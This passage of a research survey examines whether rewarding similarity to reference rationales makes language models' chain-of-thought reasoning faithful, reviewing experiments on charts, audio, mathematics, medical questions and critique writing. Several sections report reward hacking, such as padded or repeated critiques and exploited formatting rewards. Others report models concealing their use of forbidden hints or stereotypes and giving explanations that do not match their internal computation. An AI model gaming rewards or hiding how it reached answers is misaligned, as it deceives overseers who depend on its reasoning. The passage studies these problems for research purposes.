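Whatever the model writes therefore becomes input to its later computation. For the shop that sold 40 lamps in May and 25% more in June, a model that has written "25% of 40 is 10" only has to add 10 to 40, while a model that answers at once has to do the whole calculation internally.

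A similarity reward could build on this by making the model more likely to write down the useful intermediate quantities in the reference. Once the model has written them, using them is easier than working everything out again. Responses that use them are right more often, so the reward for the answer reinforces their use. A model that began by copying the form of a reference would end up computing its answers from the quantities it writes down, and its chain of thought would describe that computation faithfully.

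This works only if the problem is hard enough that the model can't skip the steps and the steps are accurate enough to be worth using. If a model's written steps are often wrong, the reward for the answer will teach it to ignore them, so training will make its written reasoning less faithful.

Sinha and colleagues offer a short proof that intermediate results help. Let X be the chart, Q the question and Y the answer, and let C\* and T\* be the true chart type and data table. Then:

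H(Y | X, Q) ≥ H(Y | X, Q, C\*, T\*)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the inequality means that learning the true type and table cannot, on average, make the answer more uncertain. This is correct, but it establishes little about training, because the model has only the table it writes, not the true one. A table derived from the chart and the question can't add information that they lacked, but it can make the answer easier to compute. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses it that way.

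### Questions about charts

Sinha and colleagues tested their rewards by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples from three sets of chart questions. The step-by-step part of their similarity reward covered the first three steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its last three columns show results on test sets whose charts and questions differ from those in training.

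| Training | ChartQA | PlotQA | ChartFC | EvoChart | ChartQAPro | ChartBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; answers directly | 82.00 | 80.50 | 74.40 | 48.72 | 25.70 | 66.04 |
| None; writes a table and steps first | 73.12 | 52.72 | 69.20 | 29.60 | 15.80 | 51.16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.08 | 74.18 | 77.30 | 46.08 | 23.56 | 64.64 |
| Rewards for answer, format and length | 76.72 | 56.22 | 58.58 | 38.88 | 17.55 | 48.10 |
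| The same, plus chart type and table | 81.80 | 76.24 | 63.85 | 51.68 | 27.66 | 65.28 |
| The same, plus similarity | 84.56 | 78.68 | 77.62 | 53.36 | 28.38 | 68.32 |

Adding the similarity reward raised accuracy on all six test sets. The most striking gain was on ChartFC, from 63.85% to 77.62%, but most of it recovered accuracy lost in training with the other rewards. The untrained model had scored 74.4% there without writing any reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references reached 77.3%.

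Elsewhere the gains range from 0.7 to 3 percentage points, with EvoChart rising from 51.68% to 53.36%. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the full training on three different samples of the data, the standard deviation was 0.86 points on EvoChart and 1.00 on ChartQAPro, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. In two other model families, adding the similarity reward improved every result on the last three test sets by 0.16 to 8.91 points. The reward probably helps accuracy, usually by a little.

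Accuracy doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on the steps it writes, but some other results bear on this. When the untrained model wrote a table and steps before answering, its score on EvoChart fell from 48.72% to 29.60%, so what it wrote evidently affected its answers. Training could have fixed this by improving the steps or by teaching the model to ignore them.

Taken at face value, the quality of the tables is evidence against the idea that correct intermediate quantities lead to correct answers. Sinha and colleagues scored each table by adding the share of column headings it missed to the share of cells it got wrong, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. On EvoChart, accuracy rose from 29.60% to 53.36% after training, but the error in the tables the answers were supposed to be based on also rose, from 0.99 to 1.22. The error rose on three of the other four sets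 they scored and fell only on ChartFC. The measure is harsh, since it counts a renamed column as missing, so the useful numbers may have improved while the column names moved further from the reference.

In one of the trained model's replies, the final answer doesn't match the steps. The question is about Spain's youth unemployment rate in January 2021. The model's table has 39, its third step confirms 39%, and its sixth step concludes that the rate was 39%. The model then gives the correct answer, 39.9, whose last digit can't have come from the steps.

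Sinha and colleagues also measured how much a rationale helps another model reach the right answer. For each question that the chart model had answered correctly, they calculated:

Δ = log P(y\* | x, a) − log P(y\* | x)

Here y\* is the right answer, x is the chart, a is the rationale, and P is the probability that a 72-billion-parameter model gives to the answer. On PlotQA, rationales from the model trained with the similarity reward scored +3.66, compared with +1.13 after supervised fine-tuning. If the logarithms are natural, a score of +3.66 means the rationale made the right answer about 39 times more probable. On EvoChart, the model trained with the similarity reward scored +0.02, and the supervised fine-tuned model scored −6.82. On ChartQA, both scores were negative, and the supervised fine-tuned model's was higher.

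The first judge, Qwen2.5VL-72B, had also written the reference rationales, so it may score text like its own more highly. A second judge, LLaVA-Next-72B, is only a partial check on this because it is built on an earlier Qwen language model. It also favoured the similarity-trained model on four of five sets, but by a much smaller margin. On EvoChart the scores were +0.23 and +0.14, and on PlotQA supervised fine-tuning was ahead by 0.001. The preference therefore extends beyond the model that wrote the references, but the two judges' shared Qwen lineage could still explain some of it.

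But both judges measured something close to plausibility. A rationale that merely states the right answer would also raise the judge's confidence in that answer, and the chart model's rationales often state the answer several times. The human study also measured plausibility, with only five graduate-level volunteers comparing unlabelled rationales for five questions that all the methods had answered correctly. On four of the questions, most volunteers preferred the similarity-trained model's rationale.

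### Questions about sound

He and colleagues argued that earlier audio models produced well-organized reasoning with little connection to the recording. They based their references on detailed descriptions of the recordings, so they expected that matching the references would push a model to attend to the audio.

A 30-billion-parameter model was trained with three sets of rewards and tested on MMAR, a benchmark of difficult questions about speech, music and other sounds. The rubric score comes from an audio reasoning competition and rates the logic and completeness of each reasoning chain, so it measures how correct and plausible the steps are.

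| Rewards | Accuracy | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 70.5% | 49.2% |
| The same, plus consistency and a thinking reward from an earlier system | 71.7% | 57.4% |
| Answer and format, plus consistency and similarity | 73.1% | 64.3% |

The untrained model, which wrote no reasoning, scored 70.1%. The consistency reward comes from a judge model that checks whether the reasoning supports the answer given.

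Replacing the thinking reward with a similarity reward added 1.4 percentage points of accuracy and 6.9 points on the rubric. This fairly compares two reward combinations, but it doesn't show which part helped. No run used the consistency reward alone, and none separated the two halves of the similarity reward, the judge's score and the embedding cosine. No run paired questions with the wrong references either, which would have shown whether the references' content mattered. Some of the rubric gain is expected, because one judge rewarded good coverage of the key steps during training.

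Because He and colleagues count similarity only when the answer is right, the reference also gives no guidance when every response in a group is wrong. Providing that guidance is one of the main arguments for similarity rewards. The remaining argument for this design is that the reward should favour well-reasoned right answers over guessed ones.

They valued the embedding cosine as a stable anchor while the model was first learning to reason, but dropped this measure of surface resemblance in the second stage because it penalized valid alternatives. After both stages, the model reached 74.0% accuracy and 65.3% on the rubric. On another benchmark, MMAU, the first stage alone slightly lowered accuracy, from 77.8% to 77.1%, and only the full sequence raised it, to 78.5%.

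The one reference that He and colleagues print in full casts doubt on their expectation about evidence. The question is which sound is clearly audible beneath a conversation, and the right answer is steady footsteps. The description of the recording includes a crowd, a mechanical hum and a metallic clatter, but no footsteps. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the reference after being given the answer and told that its reasoning should sound "like analysis, not pre-knowledge". It wrote that there was no direct evidence of footsteps, eliminated the other three options, and concluded that a busy station would naturally have people walking in it.

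A rationale based on hearing the footsteps would probably resemble this reference less than one based on elimination. The reference is itself a rationale fitted to a known answer, which is what similarity rewards are meant to discourage. One example doesn't show how common such references are in a set of almost 69,000.

He and colleagues examined the model's internals and found that training changed the upper layers most, especially the components that route each token to specialized parts of the network. They did not test whether the model's answers depended on its reasoning.

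### Rewarding the step and leaving the thinking free

Deng and colleagues' supervised reinforcement learning (SRL) rewards each written step for its similarity to the reference but does not score the private thinking before it. This makes it the most attractive of these designs for faithfulness. The private thinking is reinforced only when a better step follows it, so training tends to favour useful thinking. The effect is weak, because every token in a response shares the same advantage, and thinking that contributed nothing to a good step is reinforced as much as thinking that produced it.

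They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on four sets of competition-level problems. Each score below is the average of seven accuracy figures from those sets.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's full reasoning | 16.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's solutions | 16.3% |
| Outcome reward | 24.5% |
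| Outcome reward, starting from partial expert solutions | 26.6% |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9% |
| Similarity step by step (SRL) | 27.6% |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 28.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the expert token by token, lowered the model's score by about eight percentage points, whereas rewarding it for steps that resembled the expert's raised the score. Rewarding only the outcome had no effect, as expected from the argument about hard problems.

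The advantage over the better outcome-reward method is less secure. The printed average for SRL is 27.6%, but the seven figures behind it average 26.9%, so either the average or one of the figures is wrong. If the average is wrong, SRL is only 0.3 points ahead of the method that starts from partial solutions. Some test sets are also tiny. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so solving one more adds 3.3 points to one of the seven figures. Averaged over 32 attempts per problem, which gives steadier results, SRL rises from 10.5% to 13.2% on the 2024 AIME and slips from 7.5% to 7.1% on the 2025 one.

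In the ablations, rewarding the similarity of a whole solution improved scores by 1.3 points over no training, and rewarding each step's similarity improved them more. But in step-by-step training, the model also continues from the expert's correct steps instead of its own earlier attempts. Deng and colleagues found that giving the model the title of the next step helped further. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier exercises rather than from a more detailed reward.

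They also tried keeping the groups of responses whose similarity scores barely differed, which they normally discard. The average fell to 24.7%, almost the same as the untrained model's. The benefit of the similarity reward therefore depended on ignoring small differences in similarity.

SRL did better still on software repair, where a step is a command that the model sends to a computer. Deng and colleagues trained a coding model on 5,000 expert sessions, split into 134,000 steps. When given the relevant files, the model fixed 14.8% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 5.8% for the same model before training and 8.4% for a version that other researchers had fine-tuned. When it also had to find the files, the figures were 8.6%, 3.2% and 4.2%. The fine-tuned version learned from a different set of sessions, so its gap with the SRL model may not be due only to the training method.

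All of these results measure accuracy. Deng and colleagues also report that the trained model plans, adjusts its approach and checks its work partway through, without writing more than before. Their examples are suggestive at best. In one, the model says that Leo is the constellation outside the Milky Way, double-checks by recalling much the same facts, and names Leo again. A check like this is faithful only if it could have changed the answer, and they did not test this by altering the checks.

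They also acknowledge that the method needs expert solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and a model already competent enough to produce coherent attempts.

### Partial credit for wrong answers

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CARFT*, apply the argument about wrong answers most directly. A right answer earns 1. A wrong answer earns a smaller reward that depends on how closely the model's chain resembles the reference:

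r = 0.2 + 0.1 × ⟨e_reference, e_model⟩

The term in angle brackets is the similarity of the two embeddings and ranges from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer receives a reward between 0.1 and 0.3. A wrong answer can never outscore a right one, however closely it follows the reference.

They combine this with *contrastive learning*, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. For each right answer, training moves the embedding of the model's chain towards that of the reference for the same question and away from those of chains for other questions. The effect is hard to interpret because the embeddings come from the model being trained rather than a separate encoder, so the model can satisfy this objective by changing how it represents a chain without changing what it writes.

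Zhu and colleagues report that CARFT outperformed ReFT, a reinforcement learning method that uses the references only for initial fine-tuning, by up to 10.15 percentage points. That figure comes from a model whose ReFT training had collapsed. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, that model scored 66.11% with ReFT, 80.67% with supervised fine-tuning and 84.31% with CARFT. On a second model, where ReFT was stable, CARFT led ReFT by 0.68 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on SVAMP, another set of word problems.

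The main benefit may therefore be stability, which is a real advantage but not the same as better reasoning. The partial reward itself added half a percentage point on SVAMP, or about five of 1,000 test questions. The run that included it reached 64.2% accuracy, lower than the 64.8% that Zhu and colleagues report for CARFT in their main comparison. All these figures measure the accuracy of final answers.

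Not every similarity reward is worth keeping. Kansal and Jha found that rewarding word overlap with a reference helped somewhat, but less than rewarding reasoning that followed the links in a network of medical facts.

### Evidence from fine-tuning that imitation can raise faithfulness

None of the experiments on charts, sound, mathematics or software measured faithfulness. The best evidence that references can improve faithfulness comes from a second experiment by Yu and colleagues, which used supervised fine-tuning instead of a similarity reward.

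Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which outcome rewards had left CIR near zero, including rotating matrices, counting bits and solving small sudokus. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote explanations for these tasks as if teaching a student. The researchers fine-tuned the model they were studying on some of these explanations, without the separate final answers, and then trained it with the outcome reward as before.

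CIR ended at about 0.05 without any explanations, between about 0.18 and 0.28 with two or eight, and reached about 0.4 with 64 or 512. On the scale of the earlier worked example, 0.4 is a large dependence on the written reasoning. An outside model could also recover the answer from the chain far more often, and accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. On one matrix task, a model trained only on outcomes had written vague plans, but after fine-tuning on 64 explanations, it wrote out the matrix after each operation.

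This is what the proposed mechanism predicts. The explanations taught the model to write useful intermediate results. If answers that used those results were right more often, training on outcomes alone should have raised CIR further, and it did. Like other truncation tests, CIR has the weakness that a chain revealing its answer only in the last line also scores well. But accuracy rose at the same time, which makes it hard to argue that the new reasoning had no effect on the answers.

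It is unclear how far this result extends to similarity rewards. Fine-tuning on a worked matrix trains the model on every number in it, but an embedding reward may score a chain with the wrong numbers, or a vague plan in the right vocabulary, nearly as high as a correct chain. The exact intermediate values seem to have caused the improvement here, and they are among the things such rewards detect least reliably.

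## The case that it teaches mimicry

A better encoder could catch wrong numbers, but it would still have no information about how the model reached its answer. A similarity reward depends on only two things, the chain of thought t and the reference rationale r:

R = s(t, r)

Suppose two models answer the question about the social media chart. Model A counts the eleven names in its second step. Model B gets 11 directly from the image and then writes the same six steps. Only A's reasoning is faithful, but the texts are identical, so both models earn the same reward whatever the formula for s. Adding points for the answer, the format or the data table wouldn't separate them either, because the replies match on those too.

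The argument is sound, but it applies to any reward calculated from the reply alone. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) raises the same objection to outcome rewards, under which "nothing in the objective distinguishes a derived success from a searched one". To show that similarity rewards produce mimicry, critics also need the premise that copying the text is easier than learning the computation it describes. This is plausible for easy questions, where the model can answer without the steps, and for questions beyond the model's ability, where it can imitate the reference's vocabulary and layout but can't do its calculations.

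Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that a component trained on written explanations has "no faithfulness guarantee". They meant a separate component that explains another component's decision. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, so their warning applies less strongly here, but faithfulness still isn't guaranteed.

They also describe a common assumption in the field, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, A and B must give different answers on some input. If an experimenter deletes BeReal from the second written step and lets both models continue, A should answer 10 and B should still answer 11. Ordinary similarity training never includes such edited chains, so this difference never affects the models' rewards.

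In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give four criteria for faithfulness. Changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should result from the steps, the chain should include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. Comparing a chain with a good reference mainly helps assess its soundness, which they say is not strictly required.

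### References written by another system

The reference rationale came from a person or another model, so it wasn't written to describe how the model in training computes its answers. The similarity score doesn't show whether the reference happens to match that computation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model whose explanation of its arithmetic differs from its calculation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people wrote, but had to learn mental arithmetic without them.

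A similarity reward with schoolbook references would favour this explanation. The example is weaker evidence about chains of thought, though, because the model gave its explanation after the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, the written digits might have changed how it calculated. In another example, the model wrote out its reasoning for a problem involving the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found that it represented the square root of 64 internally. But when it claimed to calculate the cosine of a large number, they found no evidence of the calculation.

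Barez and colleagues conclude that shortcuts like the one in the addition example can be detected only by looking inside the model, because the text can be perfectly coherent. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) likewise treats faithfulness as a relation between how information flows through the model's internal states and how the text expresses it. The two followed more similar trends in faithful chains, especially near the end. A similarity reward measures only the text, so it does not measure this relation.

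Similarity training could remove visible evidence of unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. The inconsistency shows that the answer didn't come from the written calculation. If the reference has 13 throughout, a reward sensitive to numbers will push the model to write 13 both times. The model might do the written calculation properly, or it might fill in a value it got some other way. In the second case the chain would be as unfaithful as before, but a reader could no longer tell.

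### How training could still change the computation

Supporters can reply that although the reward depends only on text, training changes the parameters that produce both the text and the answer. A model trained on thousands of versions of the lamp problem, each with different figures, can't memorize every intermediate value, so it has to calculate the percentages to match the references on new problems. Training can therefore change what the model computes if the reward is sensitive to whether those percentages are right.

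But for the reply to succeed, the answer must also depend on the quantities the model writes down. A model could calculate the 10 extra lamps, write the number down, and still reach 50 by another route. The similarity reward does nothing to create that dependence, so it still has to come from the outcome reward.

Written reasoning may also affect the answer in some models and not others. Chen, Plaat and van Stein took internal features from models solving school mathematics problems with written reasoning, and inserted them into runs where the same models answered directly. This made the answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The experiment is another reason to test models of more than one size, though it didn't involve similarity rewards.

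A proper test of the reply would be to train copies of one model with and without a similarity reward, keeping everything else the same, and run intervention tests on each copy before and after training. The results would support the reply if answers came to depend more on the chain with the similarity reward than with an outcome reward alone.

Two controls would matter, as Mendi and Bent (2026) show in *Why2Speak*. They studied a model that decides whether to speak up or stay silent in a group conversation. Without written reasoning, it spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. Removing the reasoning therefore puts the model into a very different mode of operation, so its decisions could change even if they never depended on what the reasoning said. To separate the effect of removing the reasoning from the effect of its content,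 Mendi and Bent also replaced the reasoning with neutral filler.

The other control is to repeat the training with different random seeds. Mendi and Bent's model scored 0.520 on their main measure of decision quality under one reward and 0.549 under another, but the gap was within the variation between runs that differed only in seed. With a single run of each method, the gap could easily have been mistaken for a real difference. Fine-tuning on deliberately corrupted reasoning would test whether the content of the reference matters at all.

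### A comparison on medical questions

Kansal and Jha, who tried a similarity reward themselves, make the most direct accusation of mimicry. They generated multiple-choice questions by following paths through a medical knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "this drug may treat this disease", so each question came with the chain of facts behind it. The 24,660 training questions used paths of one to three links, and the 3,675 test questions used two to five.

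Their similarity reward was the Jaccard overlap with Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. The alternative was a *path-coverage* reward. If T(r) is the set of words in the model's reasoning and T(P) is the set of words naming the entities on the path, then:

coverage = |T(r) ∩ T(P)| / |T(P)|

The reward is 1.2 times the coverage, plus 0.3 if at least two path words appear, with a maximum of 1.5 and a penalty for repetition. If six of a path's eight words appear in the reasoning, the coverage is 0.75 and the reward is 1.2.

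Kansal and Jha concluded that the similarity reward encouraged "aesthetic mimicry" over logical composition. In the runs below, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on rationales. The reward in every run included a point for a correct answer. The model scored 64.98% before training.

| Reward | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 24,660 examples |
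|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 69.36% | 67.56% | 70.18% |
| Plus path coverage | 67.51% | 64.24% | 68.41% |
| Plus Jaccard similarity | 68.03% | 65.74% | 65.77% |

Path coverage beat Jaccard similarity by 2.64 percentage points with all the training data, but trailed it by 0.52 and 1.50 points with the two smaller sets. Path coverage fell by more than 3 points between the first column and the second, then rose by more than 4. Those changes are larger than any gap between the two overlap rewards, and the table gives only one figure for each combination of reward and training set, so it doesn't reliably rank them.

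It does show that, at every size, adding either overlap reward gave lower accuracy than rewarding the answer alone. One possible reason is that the model wrote only two responses to each question. With two responses, the usual GRPO calculation gives one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference in reward. At the model's starting accuracy, both responses would be right or both would be wrong on at least 54% of questions. In those cases, the answer reward alone produces no update, but adding an overlap reward produces a full-sized one, even if the responses differ by only one matching word.

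The other result against rewarding similarity is a large drop in accuracy. Kansal and Jha fine-tuned the model on 19,660 rationales, which brought it to 70.86%. When they then used reinforcement learning on the remaining 5,000 questions with all their rewards combined, accuracy fell to 55.21%. One of those rewards, for "thinking quality", gave half its credit for writing at least 20 characters and the rest for numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore". Kansal and Jha report that this reward often led to *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring rule.

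The collapse therefore can't be attributed to Jaccard similarity, which was never tested separately after fine-tuning. Combining rewards could lower the score even without it. Path coverage alone reached 79.29% and the ordinary answer reward alone reached 79.46%, but the two together reached only 68.03%.

The best combination paired path coverage with a reward of 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It reached 82.20%, compared with 79.54% for the answer reward alone, so path coverage accounts for less than a quarter of the improvement over the fine-tuned model. A larger model trained with the same combination beat its fine-tuned counterpart by 7.5 points on four-link questions and 11.1 on five-link ones, longer than any in training. That is impressive generalization, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from path coverage.

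Path coverage is itself a form of word overlap. Just listing the entities on the path would earn the full 1.5. The formula doesn't check the links between them, so claiming that a drug causes a disease scores the same as claiming that the drug treats it.

There is still good reason to expect less mimicry from path coverage than from Jaccard similarity. Both scores only count words, but coverage counts only the names of entities on the path. Suppose the model's reasoning and the reference each contain 200 distinct words and share 100 of them, for a Jaccard score of 100/300, or 0.33. If the model replaces eight unmatched words with the eight entity names on the path, which the reference also contains, the score rises to 108/292, or 0.37. Replacing them with eight conversational words from the reference, such as "okay", raises it by the same amount. Coverage would rise from 0 to 1 with the entity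 names but stay at 0 with the conversational words.

One of Kansal and Jha's own examples shows how little a right answer reveals about the reasoning. Their best model correctly answers a question about a 17-year-old with bone cancer. The question is built on a five-link path that passes through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but the model mentions neither. It also falsely states that the patient is "not yet of childbearing age" while arguing that the risk to a pregnancy matters most.

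Aesthetic mimicry is a reasonable guess about why Jaccard similarity did badly in the largest run, but the only evidence for it is accuracy results. Kansal and Jha found that shuffling the wrong answer options lowered their final model's accuracy by about one point, but this tests sensitivity to option order. They didn't alter the reasoning to see whether the answers changed.

### Higher scores without better reasoning

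Pappone and colleagues argued that an embedding reward teaches a model to explain well "rather than just mimicking surface-level features", though they acknowledged that a model might game the reward in unforeseen ways. In their comparison, judges preferred the explanations from the model trained with the embedding reward, but that model was hardly any better at answering than models trained with the other rewards. Either mimicry or real progress in explaining answers the model already knew would produce this pattern.

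Other researchers have found models inflating a score of this kind. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two replies to a prompt, write critiques of them and choose the better one. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 26% of the cases they measured, and a specialized 7-billion-parameter model in 44%. To discourage this, Wang and colleagues rewarded critiques that made the same points as a human critic.

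The first reward was recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques. This raised its reward, but its benchmark results got worse.

They then switched to the F1 score, which also accounts for precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. Padding lowers this score. If the human made three points and the model makes twelve, including all three, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.25, so F1 is 0.4. But late in long training runs, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its replies grew very long and its similarity reward kept rising, while its choices became less accurate.

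An invented example shows how repetition could raise the score. A human makes two points, and the model makes one of them along with three others, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model writes its matching point six times and the judge counts each repeat as a match, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57, above the 0.5 threshold that Wang and colleagues set for the reward. They responded to the problem of repetition by instructing the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

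Similar behaviour appears in related tasks. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names the emotions in a video learned to list many emotion words because a longer list was more likely to match the reference. The researchers added length penalties, one of which would cut the reward to a quarter if the model gave twelve words where the reference had three. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports that a medical model repeated phrases to increase a length-based reward. Neither reward measured similarity to a rationale, so these cases show only that models can learn to exploit crude text scores.

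However, crude scores do not always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that earned a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning about school mathematics problems. It wrote about six lines on average, with 6.47 in correct responses and 5.51 in incorrect ones. Arithmetic appeared in 63% of the lines in correct responses, compared with 51% in incorrect ones. This is evidence against simple padding, though subtler gaming is possible.

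These forms of gaming are all visible in the text, so a penalty for length or repetition can reduce them. Mimicry in the strict sense need not be visible, since a model that makes its choice first and then writes one concise, accurate critique would avoid any such penalty.

Wang and colleagues' main results also count against the idea that similarity rewards teach only style. They rewarded the model for matching human critiques only when it chose the right reply, and used a second model to estimate this reward where no human critique existed. Accuracy was higher than with an outcome reward alone on all seven test sets, averaging 63.4% rather than 61.6%. They report the higher average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match their seven individual scores. Of 49 critiques they labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini judged 42 correctly when it compared their main points with a human's, but only 24 when it assessed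 them directly.

Wang and colleagues also gave the critiques to another model, which used them to revise answers. The revised answers solved 87.2% of a set of programming problems when the critiques came from the similarity-trained model, and 82.3% when they came from the outcome-trained model. Copying a human critic's tone would hardly help another model fix a program, so similarity training had improved the critiques' content. But useful critiques can still be after-the-fact justifications, and the researchers did not test whether changing a critique would change the model's choice.

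## The case for rewarding faithfulness directly

Researchers who hold the third position think a reward must depend on how the model behaves when something changes, as well as on the text. Deleting BeReal from the written list would expose the difference between the two chart models. A reward based on that test would favour Model A, which counts the names, and nobody would have to write a reference rationale.

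Pres and colleagues argue that researchers can use such tests to train models as well as to evaluate them. They treat faithfulness as a form of self-consistency, in which the model acts as its chain of thought implies.

Mendi and Bent tried one of the simplest possible rewards of this kind:

r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

The bracket is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. *Dep* is 1 if the model's decision after the full reasoning differs from its decision when the reasoning is cut short. The reward for a correct decision is therefore 1.3 if the decision depended on the full chain and 1 if it didn't. This reward has the same weakness as the truncation test, since a model could get the bonus by delaying its decision until the last sentence.

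### When the scorer reads only the text

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) showed what can happen without a behavioural test. It studied preference training, in which a reward model learns from judgments of which responses are better, then scores each response from the model being trained. The reward model uses no reference rationale, but like a similarity reward, it has no access to how the trained model reached its answer.

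Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. To test whether it used them anyway, they swapped the relevant solution for an unrelated one. Before any preference training, the model's accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the relevant solution than with the unrelated one, but it acknowledged using the book only 1.6 points more often.

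The reward model widened the gap. It scored correct answers highly when the chain didn't mention the book and lower when it did. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 74.7% to 93.3%, while acknowledgment fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. In a second task, the model was told to avoid stereotypes, then chose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession. The same selection raised stereotypical choices from 56.9% to 73.1%, while acknowledgment rose less, from 22.9% to 32.6%.

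Their remedy gives the reward model the result of a causal test. They ran Llama again without the solution or the profession to see whether its answer changed. Under a broad rule, they followed any change by adding a sentence to the original response admitting that the model had used the forbidden information. Under a narrow rule, they added the sentence only if the answer was correct, or stereotypical, with the information and not without it. The reward model could then penalize a response that didn't mention using the information just as it would one that admitted it.

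They then trained Llama to prefer the responses that the reward model ranked highest. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the answer came from the forbidden information and the chain didn't acknowledge it, based on either one response or the majority of 16.

| Training | Algebra, one response | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, one response | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
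| None | 24.4 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Smaller reward model, text only | 28.3 | 35.8 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| The same, broad rule | 25.2 | 33.5 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| The same, narrow rule | 22.0 | 29.9 | 12.4 | 4.4 |
| Larger reward model, text only | 24.8 | 39.0 | 20.0 | 26.0 |
| The same, broad rule | 29.1 | 34.6 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| The same, narrow rule | 25.6 | 34.3 | 12.1 | 15.2 |

The remedy lowered the rate in 14 of the 16 comparisons with text-only scoring. It worked well for pronouns but less well for algebra. There, both rules raised the single-response rate with the larger reward model, and every trained model's majority rate stayed above the untrained model's. A lower rate doesn't always mean more honesty, because the added sentence leads the reward model to penalize use of the information, and Llama could lower the rate by using it less. Ferreira and colleagues found that Llama did use the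 information less and, in most cases, also acknowledged it more.

### Predicting the model from its chain

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought for helping a second model predict what the model that wrote it will do. The method starts with pairs of questions. In its main form, each pair is two versions of one question, one with a cue, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key, and one without. They trained on six kinds of cue and kept six more for testing. The training cues made gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, switch its answer on 35% of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Each question had only two options, so every switch was either towards the cue or away from it.

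The model answers both versions. A second model, the *simulator*, then reads the cued question with the chain and answer, and predicts the first model's answer to the version without the cue:

F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the cued question, r the chain, y the answer, x′ the question without the cue, y′ the model's answer to it, and g the simulator's prediction. Suppose the model answers B when the question includes the professor's opinion and A when it doesn't. If the chain presents B as an independent conclusion, the simulator will probably predict B, and F is 0. If the chain attributes B to the professor's opinion, the simulator can predict A, and F is 1. When the opinion makes no difference, a chain that attributes the answer to it misleads the simulator, so the model can't score well by always citing the cue.

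The simulator also makes a prediction without the chain, and the weight of each training example depends on whether the chain improved or worsened the simulator's prediction.

When a chain fails the test, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the rewritten chain more likely and the original less likely. Apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm stable, the loss is:

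L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

The plus sign marks the rewritten chain and its answer, the minus sign marks the originals, and R is the example's weight. The cycle of answering, testing, rewriting and training runs for up to six rounds.

So this method also teaches by imitation. Unlike with a reference rationale, the model writes the target to fit its own observed behaviour, and Hase and Potts keep the target only if it predicts that behaviour.

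The measure of success was the *G-mean*, the square root of recall times specificity. Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected answers that it leaves unflagged. A simulator that flagged every answer, or none, would score 0.

gpt-oss-120b's G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, which are about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%. Predictions made without the chain barely changed, so the improvement came from the content of the chains. Prompting for faithful reasoning was much less effective than training for it. Even the best prompt for Qwen3-235B, which described the test itself, left the model 25 points behind the trained version.

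Rewriting also beat reinforcement learning on the same reward. It reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On unfamiliar cues, rewriting scored 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain from 137 words to 187, while rewriting kept it about the same, at 133.

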